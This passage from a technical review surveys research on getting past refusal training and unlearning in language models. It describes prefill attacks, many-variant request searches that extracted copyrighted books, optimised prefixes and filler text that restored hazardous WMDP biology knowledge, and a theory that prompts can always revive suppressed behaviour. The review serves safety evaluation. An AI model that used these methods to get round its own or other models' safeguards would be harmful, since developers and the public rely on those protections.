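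In *FalseReject* (2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained base models on answers that separate the safe readings of a sensitive question from the unsafe ones, and measured both behaviour and general ability. They measured divergence in three models. In two, it stayed high well past the fifth token and far above that of the developers' own chat versions. In the third, it also stayed above that of the official version. They also compared five models with versions trained on general data alone, and the MMLU scores differed by at most about two points in either direction. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 54.0% with the safety data and 52.2% without it.

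*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and used the opening's influence. Its models first assess what the user wants, then write a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded the correct decision, provided that some reply followed. Even before this training, every reply was safe when the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, the training raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% in conversations designed to wear down a model's refusals, while the model's average on six tests of general ability went from 66.3% to 66.8%. The model also refused more harmless requests, up from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test.

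Both studies show that training can change refusals considerably while leaving general knowledge nearly unchanged. Neither used a benchmark of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP, so they cannot rule out a small loss in the subjects that the models learned to refuse. Łucki and colleagues tested for such a loss more directly by comparing DPO refusal training with unlearning on hazardous questions. A high divergence deep into an answer doesn't show whether a model has lost knowledge, because it measures only how much the outputs changed.

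### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, so a refusal can begin before the first token of the reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models of this kind, generating five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and then five replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain were much more consistent in whether they refused than replies to the same prompt overall. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

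To locate the turning point, the researchers chose prompts for which different chains led to opposite outcomes. They cut each chain off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model finish it ten times from each point. In a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the result. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in a Qwen model also trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

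In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became predictable more gradually as the reasoning went on. OpenAI had trained this model to reason about its safety policies, whereas DeepSeek documented no safety-specific training for the two smaller models. That difference may explain the result, but the models differ in many other ways. The selection of prompts also matters, because it excluded requests that a model always refused or always answered.

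Changing the model's reasoning may therefore affect whether it refuses, even when changing the start of its reply does not. A prefill that only opens the reply may fail because the model has already decided to refuse while reasoning. The tester might then wrongly conclude that the refusal is deep, when a different first sentence of reasoning would have reversed it.

### A theory that predicts recovery

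Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, set out conditions under which a prompt can always bring back behaviour that training has made rare. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the badly behaved component before any prompt. In this picture, alignment makes $\alpha$ small but not zero. This fits the earlier formula for RLHF, in which finite rewards never reduce a probability to zero.

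A prompt changes the weights of the components in the same way that evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. If the prompt $s$ is more typical of the badly behaved component, that component gains weight:

$$\alpha_s = \frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s) + (1 - \alpha) P_+(s)}$$

Suppose the badly behaved component starts with a weight of 0.001, and a tester writes five sentences, each four times as likely under that component as under the other. Together they are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ times as likely, which raises the component's weight to about 51%. Two more sentences raise it to about 94%. If training had made the starting weight a thousand times smaller, one in a million, the tester would need ten sentences to reach 51%, only twice as many.

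The main theorem turns this into a guarantee. If the badly behaved component has an average score of $\gamma$ or worse on some scale of behaviour from −1 to 1, there is a prompt that brings the whole model to within $\epsilon$ of $\gamma$, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly an average sentence from the badly behaved component distinguishes that component from the other. In the example, the weight is 0.001 and the factor is four, so $\beta$ is $\log 4$ and a prompt of eight sentences is enough for an $\epsilon$ of 0.1.

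Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama models and two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Their estimates of $\log(1/\alpha)$ ranged from 18 to 30, which corresponds to a starting weight between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. But their estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 5 to 20, so a single sentence could shift the odds by a factor of 150 or much more. In a test on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, about three disagreeable sentences made it write disagreeable ones itself. A system prompt that encouraged good behaviour delayed this by roughly one sentence.

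They also found that $\beta$ was about five times as large for the chat model as for the base model. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would shorten the prompt needed to bring it back.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture, but the proof requires a badly behaved component that stays bad after every possible prompt, and that each further sentence continues to distinguish from the other component. Training a model to refuse after the kind of prompt that used to work may leave no such component. The training on harmful starts seems to have done something like this for prefill, although other attacks still worked. The evidence from successive sentences may also weaken as they begin to repeat one another. Wolf and colleagues can allow for some weakening,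 but the prompt must then be longer.

Nobody can take the two components out of a model and inspect them, so the experiments used substitutes. A copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly stood in for the bad component, and the original chat model stood in for the good one. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, but argue that it is good enough to be useful because prompts from the fine-tuned copy still changed the chat model in the way their theory predicts.

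Recovery is harder in a conversation because a refusal becomes part of the text the model reads next and counts as evidence for the well-behaved component. In the example above, a reply that is four times as likely under that component would cancel one of the tester's sentences. The tester has to write enough to outweigh the model's replies, and a limit on prompt length could in theory prevent this. Choosing the best-behaved of $n$ replies also makes recovery harder, but not by much, because it adds only $\log n$ to the sum in brackets.

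The theory also describes behaviour, not stored knowledge. If the model has not stored a fact, raising the weight of a component that answers rather than refuses will produce a wrong answer. The theory can therefore predict that a prompt will overcome a refusal, but a tester still has to check whether the answer is right.

### Passages that the prompt could not have supplied

Long passages of existing text allow a much stricter check, because a short prompt cannot contain them and a model cannot plausibly guess them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) looked for such passages by comparing the output of gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, with nine terabytes of web text. They counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens were identical. Chance matches of that length were very unlikely, because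 apart from direct quotations they had found no overlap longer than 25 tokens between news articles written after the training data was collected.

The researchers first asked the chat model to continue random snippets, which recovered very little memorised text. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a matching passage, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat training. Then they found a type of prompt that made the chat model abandon its usual style and write like a base model. For $200, they obtained more than 10,000 different passages word for word, none of which were in the prompts. The longest was over 4,000 characters.

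This result is better evidence about chat training in general than about refusals. The first prompts failed partly because the model had learned to reply to messages instead of continuing them, and a developer might teach that without intending to hide the training data. Something similar happened with the censored Chinese models when testers dropped the chat format.

Refusals played a larger part in a later study of whole books, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which tested four deployed models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue, and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers tried random variants of the request until one worked. The table shows the best results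 for the first Harry Potter novel. The share of the book includes only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

| Model | Variants tried | Share of the book | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed from model to model, so these figures do not show which of them memorised most.

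The researchers did use the book in their search for a working variant, because they stopped when a reply roughly matched the next words. But picking one request out of 5,179 can convey at most about 12 bits of information, and a passage of 821 words contains thousands. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended. None of the models could continue even its opening. The other books had been in circulation for years, and the text the models reproduced from them must have come from training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from fine-tuning experiments, which brought back long passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

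Most of the attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Some of these books may not be in the weights word for word. When prompted for *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 reproduced characters and events but no passage long enough to count. Like the adversarial compression ratio, this test does not detect knowledge of a story unless the model reproduces its wording.

In other cases, the model could probably have produced more text than it did. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of Harry Potter. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. This method also supplied the model with more of each book, since the prompt for each chapter included its opening sentence, but the prompts did not contain the long passages that followed. GPT-4.1 also sometimes refused a request and later accepted an identical one.

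Some of the obstacles were outside the models' weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about copyrighted material, which suggests that a separate filter blocked the output. A test of a deployed service therefore measures the model and its filters together. Recovering a passage is still good evidence about the weights, but a blocked reply may show only that the filter worked.

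### Behaviour that the prompt creates

When a prompt recovers a chapter of a novel, the chapter was in the weights. It is harder to conclude that a villain was in the weights when a prompt makes a model act like one. Wolf and colleagues would describe the villain as a component of the model that was there all along, with a small weight that the prompt increased. But a model that can follow instructions and write fiction can use those general abilities to play a villain that the prompt describes, even if that character was not already in the weights.

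The experiment with disagreeable sentences does not show which of these descriptions is correct. The prompt consisted of examples of the behaviour, so a model that continues a text in the same style would have produced more of them. Autoregressive consistency, the tendency that Lyu and colleagues describe, would be enough to explain the result without a hidden disagreeable character.

When testing for stored facts, a tester can check that the answer was not in the prompt. The equivalent check for behaviour is whether the prompt describes or demonstrates what the model then does. If a model becomes hostile after a request to play a hostile character, the tester has learned mainly that it accepts such requests. If it becomes hostile in response to many unrelated prompts that neither mention nor display hostility, a disposition in the model is a better explanation. A role-play prompt can still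 be good evidence of stored knowledge if the character states facts that the prompt did not supply, because those facts come from the weights.

The reverse mistake is to treat a disposition as fake because some prompt defeats it. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to direct requests, while its base model gave them to more than two thirds. This large difference in behaviour came from a change in the weights. Suppose one harmful request in a hundred comes with a prefill that works 57% of the time, and the chat model refuses the other 99. It would then give harmful answers to 0.57% of harmful requests, about 1/120 of the base model's rate on direct requests.

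How much that reduction matters depends on the harm. For insults or bad advice, the average across all users matters most, so a disposition that holds in ordinary use prevents most of the damage. But if a model helps with a biological weapon, a single answer to the wrong person could do serious harm, and the people who most want that answer will probably search hardest for a prompt that works.

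## Unlearning: what prompts recover, method by method

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich made Llama 2 forget Harry Potter by fine-tuning it on text that replaced the books' names and terms with generic words. They then had the model complete passages related to the series, and GPT-4 rated how much knowledge of the series the completions seemed to show. The new model, "Who's Harry Potter", scored 77% lower than the original.

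At the time, most tests of unlearning were no harder than this. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) list 17 earlier papers, none of which included tests with jailbreaks or other languages. Lynch and colleagues tried both on the Harry Potter model. Two jailbreak prompts modestly raised its familiarity score. Supplying the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series also raised the score modestly, though a summary contains some of the terms that earn a high score. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian showed little, because the original model also did much worse in those languages.

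The unlearning failed most clearly on a different kind of question. The unlearned model did about as well as the original on trivia about the books, and slightly better on short-answer questions. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score suited the training unusually well. A model scores high by using the books' vocabulary, which the training had taught it to avoid.

### Scores on the WMDP biology questions

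Newer methods resist plain questions much better, and most evidence on them comes from the biology part of WMDP. Jang and colleagues tested eight methods with prompts anyone could write, such as rewordings, worked examples and filler text. Łucki and colleagues used optimised prefixes, opening passages that an automated search tunes to make the unlearned model behave more like the original.

Diamant and colleagues used both kinds of prompt on five methods. Besides RMU, ELM and NPO, they tested SimNPO, a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model, and OrthoGrad, which adjusts each unlearning step so that it interferes less with what the model should keep. Their benchmark, WMDP++, adds these attacks to WMDP, along with 100 harmless expert-level questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, on topics that border on the hazardous ones. GPT-5.2 wrote these boundary questions.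 A human expert checked the cybersecurity set, but only language models checked the biology set.

In the table, an ordinary prompt is one that testers can write without using the model's weights, including scripted conversations. Where a study tried several such prompts, the table gives the best score. The recovery fraction uses the better of the two prompt scores.

| Model and training | Study | Original | After training | Best ordinary prompt | Optimised prefix | Recovery fraction | MMLU before and after training |
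|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, ELM | Jang and colleagues | 66.5% | about 30% | 57.3% | – | 75% | – |
| Zephyr, ELM | Diamant and colleagues | 65.9% | 26.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 74% | 59%, 53% |
| Zephyr, RMU | Łucki and colleagues | 64.4% | 29.9% | – | 53.9% | 70% | 58%, 57% |
| Zephyr, RMU | Diamant and colleagues | 65.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 36.4% | 14% | 59%, 58% |
| Zephyr, NPO | Łucki and colleagues | 64.4% | 29.5% | – | 46.0% | 47% | 58%, 52% |
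| Zephyr, NPO | Diamant and colleagues | 65.9% | 25.3% | 27.2% | 51.7% | 65% | 59%, 42% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | Diamant and colleagues | 65.9% | 45.6% | 33.5% | 41.4% | none | 59%, 47% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | Diamant and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.7% | 29.6% | 47.4% | 47% | 59%, 53% |
| Zephyr, DPO refusal training | Łucki and colleagues | 64.4% | 27.9% | – | 49.0% | 58% | 58%, 50% |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | Diamant and colleagues | 69.1% | 33.2% | 39.1% | 49.1% | 44% | 60%, 54% |
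| Llama-3-8B, RMU | Diamant and colleagues | 69.1% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 28.1% | 7% | 60%, 40% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | Diamant and colleagues | 69.1% | 29.5% | 26.5% | 54.2% | 62% | 60%, 49% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | Diamant and colleagues | 69.1% | 26.1% | 24.7% | 60.1% | 79% | 60%, 37% |
| Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad | Diamant and colleagues | 69.1% | 27.4% | 24.8% | 62.5% | 84% | 60%, 54% |

### ELM

The Hindi filler text that Jang and colleagues put before the questions brought back about three quarters of the accuracy that ELM had taken away:

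$$\frac{57.3 - 30}{66.5 - 30} \approx 0.75$$

Diamant and colleagues reached almost the same fraction with worked examples from school and college biology. A scripted conversation that moved step by step towards the hazardous topic scored nearly as high, at 54%. The optimised prefix, which requires full access to the weights, reached only 49%, so on this model that access gave a tester no advantage over using a few worked examples.

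Worked examples also brought back harmless knowledge. After ELM, Zephyr answered 28% of the biology boundary questions correctly, down from 98%. It got 93% right when the prompt included other boundary questions as examples, and 77% when the examples were WMDP questions. ELM had suppressed a good deal of safe biology along with the hazardous kind, and most of that safe knowledge was still in the weights.

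ELM trains a model to write like a novice on the unwanted subject, which suggests why this happens. A series of biology questions with correct answers is evidence that the writer is not a novice, and may push the model back towards its old predictions. But this can't explain the Hindi filler, which shows no expertise. Jang and colleagues suggest that unusual token sequences may disrupt the suppression, but leave the idea for later work. Perhaps ELM teaches a model to suppress answers only in contexts like those in its training, so almost any unfamiliar context weakens the suppression.

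The best prompt also depends on the model. Worked examples raised the ELM version of Llama-3-8B from 33% to only 39%, a recovery fraction of 16%, while the optimised prefix raised it to 49%. But Jang and colleagues found that filler text worked to some extent on every ELM model they tried, including versions of Mistral and Llama 3.

### RMU

Rewording the prompt does little against RMU. Jang and colleagues saw no meaningful change with any of their prompts. Łucki and colleagues tried paraphrases, translations into less common languages, worked examples and changes to the chat format, and none helped much.

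RMU changes how the model processes hazardous text, which makes it hard to bypass with prompts. Łucki and colleagues traced the model's activations on one question about virulence factors. The activations looked normal until the first token of the word "virulence", and RMU's noise was present from then on. A paraphrase still has to mention the topic, so it triggers the same disruption.

Prefilling fails for a similar reason. When Łucki and colleagues supplied the beginning of a correct answer, the RMU model continued it with gibberish, no matter how long the beginning was. Supplying the start of an answer often overcomes a refusal, but RMU disrupts the model earlier, while it processes the question.

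Examples from a related subject can even lower an unlearned model's score. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, asked models a question after a conversation about other questions. Their RMU version of Llama-3-8B normally scored 55% on MMLU. It scored 61% after a conversation about sociology, but 23% after one about WMDP biology. Hazardous words early in the conversation had spoiled its answers to unrelated questions later. A tester who puts biology examples before a question is therefore likely to disrupt an RMU model before it reaches the question. This probably explains why WMDP examples lowered the score of the RMU version of Zephyr from 32% to 25% in the tests by Diamant and colleagues.

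The usual automated search looks for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing, but forcing that opening doesn't help here. Łucki and colleagues instead searched for a prefix that keeps the model from reacting to the topic. With this prefix, the RMU version of Zephyr scored 53.9%, a recovery fraction of 70%. Diamant and colleagues later attacked the same model with the same kind of search and got 36.4%, a recovery fraction of 14%.

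The two experiments used the same public checkpoint, the same 1,273 questions and the same rule for reading answers from the probabilities, and their starting scores differ by less than two points. Diamant and colleagues ran the code that Łucki and colleagues had published, but with different search settings. They penalised prefixes that read unnaturally, a penalty that Łucki and colleagues had dropped. They also ran the search in two stages, while Łucki and colleagues repeatedly restarted it from earlier prefixes. Neither paper shows which difference mattered.

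The gap of more than 17 points must come mostly from the search. Łucki and colleagues tuned the prefix on six questions, but leaked answers from those could add at most half a point to the total. They also compared at least 24 prefixes for this model, and picking the best of that many would add only two or three points by luck. Since the weights were the same in both experiments, the higher score is the better guide to what they contain, and a third search might find more. Someone who saw only the 36.4% would have concluded that RMU had removed most of the knowledge.

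Łucki and colleagues came closer still to the original model's performance by altering the questions themselves. Inserting stray characters at arbitrary positions made little difference. They then used the model's activations to locate the words that triggered the noise, and broke up only those. On these altered questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model. This looks like almost complete recovery, but in an example that the paper prints, the alterations are densest in the correct option, so they might also have served as a hint. The altered questions also helped the DPO and NPO models, although the researchers had tailored them to RMU. Either recovered knowledge or a hint could explain that.

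A prefix can also restore fluent text without restoring knowledge. Prefixes that made the RMU model give coherent, confident answers were fairly easy to find, but many of those answers were wrong. Among the 24 prefixes, those that produced the most natural text were not always the most accurate, so a tester who judged jailbreaks by how cooperative the model sounded could have missed the most accurate ones.

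### When resistance comes from damage

Even the optimised prefix recovered little from Llama-3-8B after RMU, raising the score only from 25.0% to 28.1%. But this model had lost much more than hazardous knowledge. Its MMLU score had fallen from 60% to 40%, and its score on the safe biology boundary questions had fallen from 100% to 26%, about the same as guessing. The result is therefore weak evidence that unlearning removed the dangerous material in particular.

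The cybersecurity version of the same model, an extreme case, scored 26.6% on the hazardous questions before the attacks and no higher after any of them, so it looked perfectly robust. But it also scored 23% on MMLU, slightly below chance. Since it could no longer answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, no prompt could show much about what it knew.

General damage explains much less on Zephyr. The public RMU checkpoint lost only about one point on MMLU, although its score on the biology boundary questions fell from 98% to 47%. MMLU covers so many subjects that even a large loss in one area of biology barely changes the total. Jang and colleagues similarly found that some of the other methods that resisted their prompts preserved the model's general ability, while others, including gradient difference and a variant of RMU, lowered its score on a short version of MMLU.

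Low scores on safe questions don't prove that the safe knowledge is gone, either. The ELM version of Zephyr seemed to have lost the boundary material until worked examples brought it back. SimNPO cut Llama-3-8B's MMLU score to 37%, but with an optimised prefix the model still answered 60% of the hazardous questions correctly. A damaged model may still hold a lot of knowledge that ordinary prompts don't recover.

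### NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad

Worked examples and scripted conversations recovered almost no accuracy in the NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad versions of Llama-3-8B. An optimised prefix raised accuracy from 29.5% to 54.2% for NPO, from 26.1% to 60.1% for SimNPO, and from 27.4% to 62.5% for OrthoGrad, which is within seven points of the original model. Testing only ordinary prompts would have given Diamant and colleagues no sign that most of the lost accuracy was recoverable.

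With worked examples, SimNPO's ordinary score was exactly 24.67% whichever set of examples the researchers used, and RMU got the same score with two of the sets. Guessing would give scores that vary from one set to the next, so the repeated figure suggests that the model chose the same letter for nearly every question and was right only when that letter was correct. If so, the prompts with examples did not test its knowledge of biology at all.

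The optimised prefix has an advantage over ordinary prompts because the search for it compares the unlearned model with the original and keeps changes to the text that bring the two closer together internally. Diamant and colleagues conclude from this contrast that unlearned models are relatively safe from people without full access. That may be true of someone who has no prefix to start from, but anyone can reuse one that has already been found.

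SimNPO on Zephyr was the only case where no prompt helped. The unlearning had been weak, leaving a score of 45.6%, and every prompt lowered that score, disrupting the model more than it recovered knowledge. The prefix lowered it to 41.4%, and a fixed dialogue meant to secure the model's cooperation lowered it to 27.8%.

Results on the cybersecurity questions were similar, but the changes were smaller. The original Llama-3-8B scored only 44.4%, which left less accuracy for unlearning to remove. The optimised prefix raised SimNPO from 27.6% to 38.7% and OrthoGrad from 27.6% to 40.0%, recovering about two thirds and three quarters of the lost accuracy, respectively. For ELM, it recovered only about a fifth.

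### Refusal training and unlearning on the same model

Li and colleagues claim that unlearning protects more deeply than refusal training. To test this, Łucki and colleagues suppressed the same hazardous knowledge in three versions of Zephyr, one with DPO refusal training and two with the unlearning methods NPO and RMU. All three versions scored below 30% at first. An optimised prefix raised the scores to 49.0% for DPO, 46.0% for NPO and 53.9% for RMU.

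These scores are too close together to rank the methods. When Łucki and colleagues repeated the test with the chat format, DPO scored 47.8%, NPO 49.4% and RMU 51.4%, so DPO and NPO changed places. Diamant and colleagues found NPO well above RMU, at 51.7% to 36.4%, which reverses their order, though they used a different NPO checkpoint. The scores from the two searches on the same RMU model differed by more than twice the largest gap between methods in either of Łucki and colleagues' comparisons. The RMU search also included changes designed for RMU, so the three methods did not face quite the same attack.

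The results still count against the claim that unlearning offers a different kind of protection from refusal training. If NPO or RMU had removed the knowledge, no prefix could have raised the model's scores to the level of a model that had only learned to refuse. Each method left enough knowledge in the weights for one short prefix to recover about half or more of the lost accuracy.

Refusal training with DPO worked best in the prompt format used for training. When Łucki and colleagues trained a model only on prompts in the chat format, it scored 28.7% on WMDP biology with the format and 46.8% without it, so removing a few formatting markers undid about half of the effect. A model trained only without the format scored 45.9% without it and 61.7% with it. The researchers solved the problem by using the format in half of the training examples. DPO also lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by about eight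 points, compared with six for NPO and one for RMU.

### Did unlearning suppress key words or sentence templates?

If the facts are still in the weights, the training must have changed something else. Two research teams have proposed explanations, one about the words in the question and the other about the wording of the answer.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked at which words in a question a model relies on. They removed one token at a time and measured how much less probable the answer became:

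$$C(x_i, y) = \text{LP}(x, y) - \text{LP}(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $x_i$ is the removed token, $y$ is the answer, and LP is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. A large positive value means the answer depended heavily on that token. The researchers applied this measure to six combinations of unlearning methods on three models, with questions from BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books and WMDP biology.

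On the news questions, unlearned models relied on roughly the same words as before unlearning in 70% of cases when they still answered correctly, but in only 35% when they answered wrongly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by drawing the model's focus away from the key words. But they measured each word's influence on whatever answer the model gave, and a different answer would naturally depend on different words. The shift in focus could therefore be a result of the wrong answer as easily as its cause. On WMDP the difference was much smaller, 24% against 18%.

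Their recovery experiment is a better test. They added a short instruction to the question, telling the unlearned model to focus on some of the words that had most influenced the original model. This recovered 51% of the forgotten answers on news, 31% on Harry Potter and 54% on WMDP. Randomly sampling several replies without the instruction recovered 34%, 15% and 31%, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues tried several selections of key words for each question, so luck probably inflates the WMDP result. Three random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 58% of the time. The RMU results also suggest lucky guessing, since the instruction recovered 63% of the forgotten answers on WMDP but only 10% on news and 14% on Harry Potter, where there were no options to guess from. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the other methods' results on news. When NPO was combined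 with either of two safeguards for retained knowledge, prompting recovered about 70% of what had seemed forgotten.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, looked at the answers instead. They worked with TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and focused on questions that give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the full name. The answers all follow nearly the same pattern, with a standard phrase that repeats the details of the birth and then the name. The researchers compared how improbable unlearning made the standard phrase and the name:

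$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{name}}}$$

Each $L$ is the average negative log probability of the tokens in that part of the answer, so it grows as they become less likely. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Training suppressed the answers' shared phrase much more than the names it was supposed to erase.

Prefill can test this account. If unlearning has suppressed mostly the phrase, a model given the phrase should supply the name. Yoon and colleagues prefilled the answer up to the name, adding nothing that wasn't in the question. The unlearned model then gave the exact name about 90% of the time, at stages of unlearning where it rarely did so unaided. The set had only ten authors, so that is about nine names, but a model could hardly guess even one full name by chance. As with refusals, training had changed the start of the answer more than what followed.

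Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that training could no longer lower the loss by targeting one pattern. After this change, supplying the opening recovered 30% of the names at an early stage and none later. The model also retained more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, including facts about the other invented authors. The improvement shows that the original weakness came partly from repetitive training data. But the researchers had designed the training to defeat this kind of prompt, so the result doesn't show that the names have left the weights.

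Both explanations can be true. A model may respond less to the words in a question that identify the fact, and also avoid the phrase that would normally introduce it. Neither explanation fits RMU especially well. Its noise begins at a hazardous word and spreads to everything after it, which would explain why emphasizing key words and supplying an opening both tend to fail.

### Conversations and translations

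Pan and Wang tested whether telling a model to try again is enough to bring back knowledge after unlearning. They used three unlearning methods, gradient ascent (ordinary training in reverse), NPO and RMU, on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr. In one test they told the model that its answer was wrong and excluded that option from its second attempt.

The scores after a second attempt look high even for a model that knows nothing. It would get 25% right at first, and then a third of the rest:

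$$0.25 + 0.75 \times \frac{1}{3} = 0.50$$

The NPO version of Llama scored 70%. Of the questions it first got wrong, it answered 60% correctly on the second attempt, against 33% expected from guessing. The gradient ascent version answered 68% of such questions correctly. RMU stayed close to chance on both models, with 37% on Llama and 35% on Zephyr.

Pan and Wang also asked models to reconsider without saying whether their first answer was right, so a guesser would still score 25%. The NPO version of Llama rose from 24.9% to 47.8%, a recovery fraction of 54%. It changed its answer on only 26% of the questions, so at least 88% of the changes were from a wrong answer to the right one. If it had been guessing, only about a third of its changes from wrong answers would have been correct. The same request did not help the NPO version of Zephyr, which changed its answer on about 1% of the questions.

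Both NPO models scored close to chance on MMLU in a single turn, so the unlearning had been heavy-handed. Training them even harder made recovery less likely, but the models also stopped revising their answers when told of a mistake. Pan and Wang attribute this to rigidity rather than deeper removal. A developer could not tell the two apart from the robustness score.

Earlier conversation on an unrelated subject had a smaller effect. After questions about sociology, one NPO version of Llama rose from 26% to 33% on the hazardous biology questions. The gain is small, but the conversation could not have taught the model any of the answers.

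In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning with more persistent attacks. They trained a small Llama model on TOFU and made it forget two of the invented authors by four methods, including NPO, SimNPO and RMU. Another language model then wrote and revised prompts to extract facts about them. The prompts included role play, false claims of authority and requests to complete a partly written text. They succeeded 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% on the model before unlearning. Several of the methods had earlier scored very well on a standard measure of how closely an unlearned model resembles one that never saw those authors.

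These success rates probably overstate how much knowledge the models retained. Gupta and colleagues counted a reply as a success if a judge model scored it above 0.2 out of 1 for revealing the reference answer, and when they checked ten replies by hand, they agreed with the judge on seven. The attacking model revised its prompts in response to the judge's scores, much like the prompt-writer that Diamant and colleagues abandoned because it leaked answers. A model never trained on anything about the two authors might therefore have a success rate well above zero. The test covered only 40 questions, though Gupta and colleagues tried all eight kinds of attack against each method on every question.

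Plain translation recovered very little by comparison. When Gupta and colleagues asked the same questions in seven other languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Japanese, only 2.95% of the replies leaked the answer. They did not rewrite these questions to make them more effective, and a model with 3 billion weights may have trouble stating in Japanese a fact it learned in English. There is no score for the original model on the same translations, so the low figure could reflect forgetting, weak language skills or both.

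## Fine-tuning as a check on what prompts fail to find

When every prompt has failed, a tester can train the model a little further and see whether the knowledge comes back. But this training can also teach the model things it didn't know. Suppose the model that denies the Great Fire gives the right date after training on a few articles about English history. It may have learned the date again if one of the articles mentioned 1666, but if none did, the weights almost certainly held it already.

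A model that regains a subject quickly, say after 50 steps of training, may have kept most of its knowledge, or the subject may just be easy to learn. Deeb and Roger point out that testers have no reliable baseline for telling these two cases apart, and that some defences slow relearning on purpose. A more reliable test is to train the model on material that doesn't contain the answers, such as other facts from the forget set or text on a different subject.

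### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger begin with independent facts, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. For example, knowing when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. The developer applies unlearning to all the facts. The tester then splits them at random into two sets, T and V, trains the model on T and tests it on V. Training on T can't teach the model the answers in V, so if it now gets them right, they were still in the weights after unlearning.

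This turns the search for a good unlearning method into a contest:

$$U^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{U}\ \max_{\text{attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights, $U_{T \cup V}$ is unlearning applied to both sets of facts, and $\text{Attack}_T$ is anything a tester can do with the resulting weights and the facts in T. The best method, $U^*$, is the one that holds the strongest attack to the lowest average accuracy on V. Deeb and Roger tried only one attack, retraining on T, so the strongest attack would recover at least as much as theirs did.

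They ran most of their experiments on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using three sets of facts from pretraining. The first consisted of twentieth-century events and their years. The second came from MMLU, whose subjects they grouped into ten categories with little overlap so that T and V covered different fields. For the third, they cut the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP from 3,260 to 785 by removing near-duplicates and questions that relied on the same skill. Each test used 628 facts for T and 157 for V.

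The researchers compared gradient difference, RMU and training the model on sentences that state each wrong option as if it were true. They applied unlearning to facts written as ordinary sentences, then retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because unlearning is supposed to remove a fact in any format. They considered only models whose accuracy on the retain set had fallen by no more than 5%.

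For all three methods and all three sets of pretrained facts, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Both accuracies include lucky guesses, so if the original scored 64%, the unlearned model scored at least 56%, which is about 80% of the way from chance to the original's score. Retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten years when the researchers increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%.

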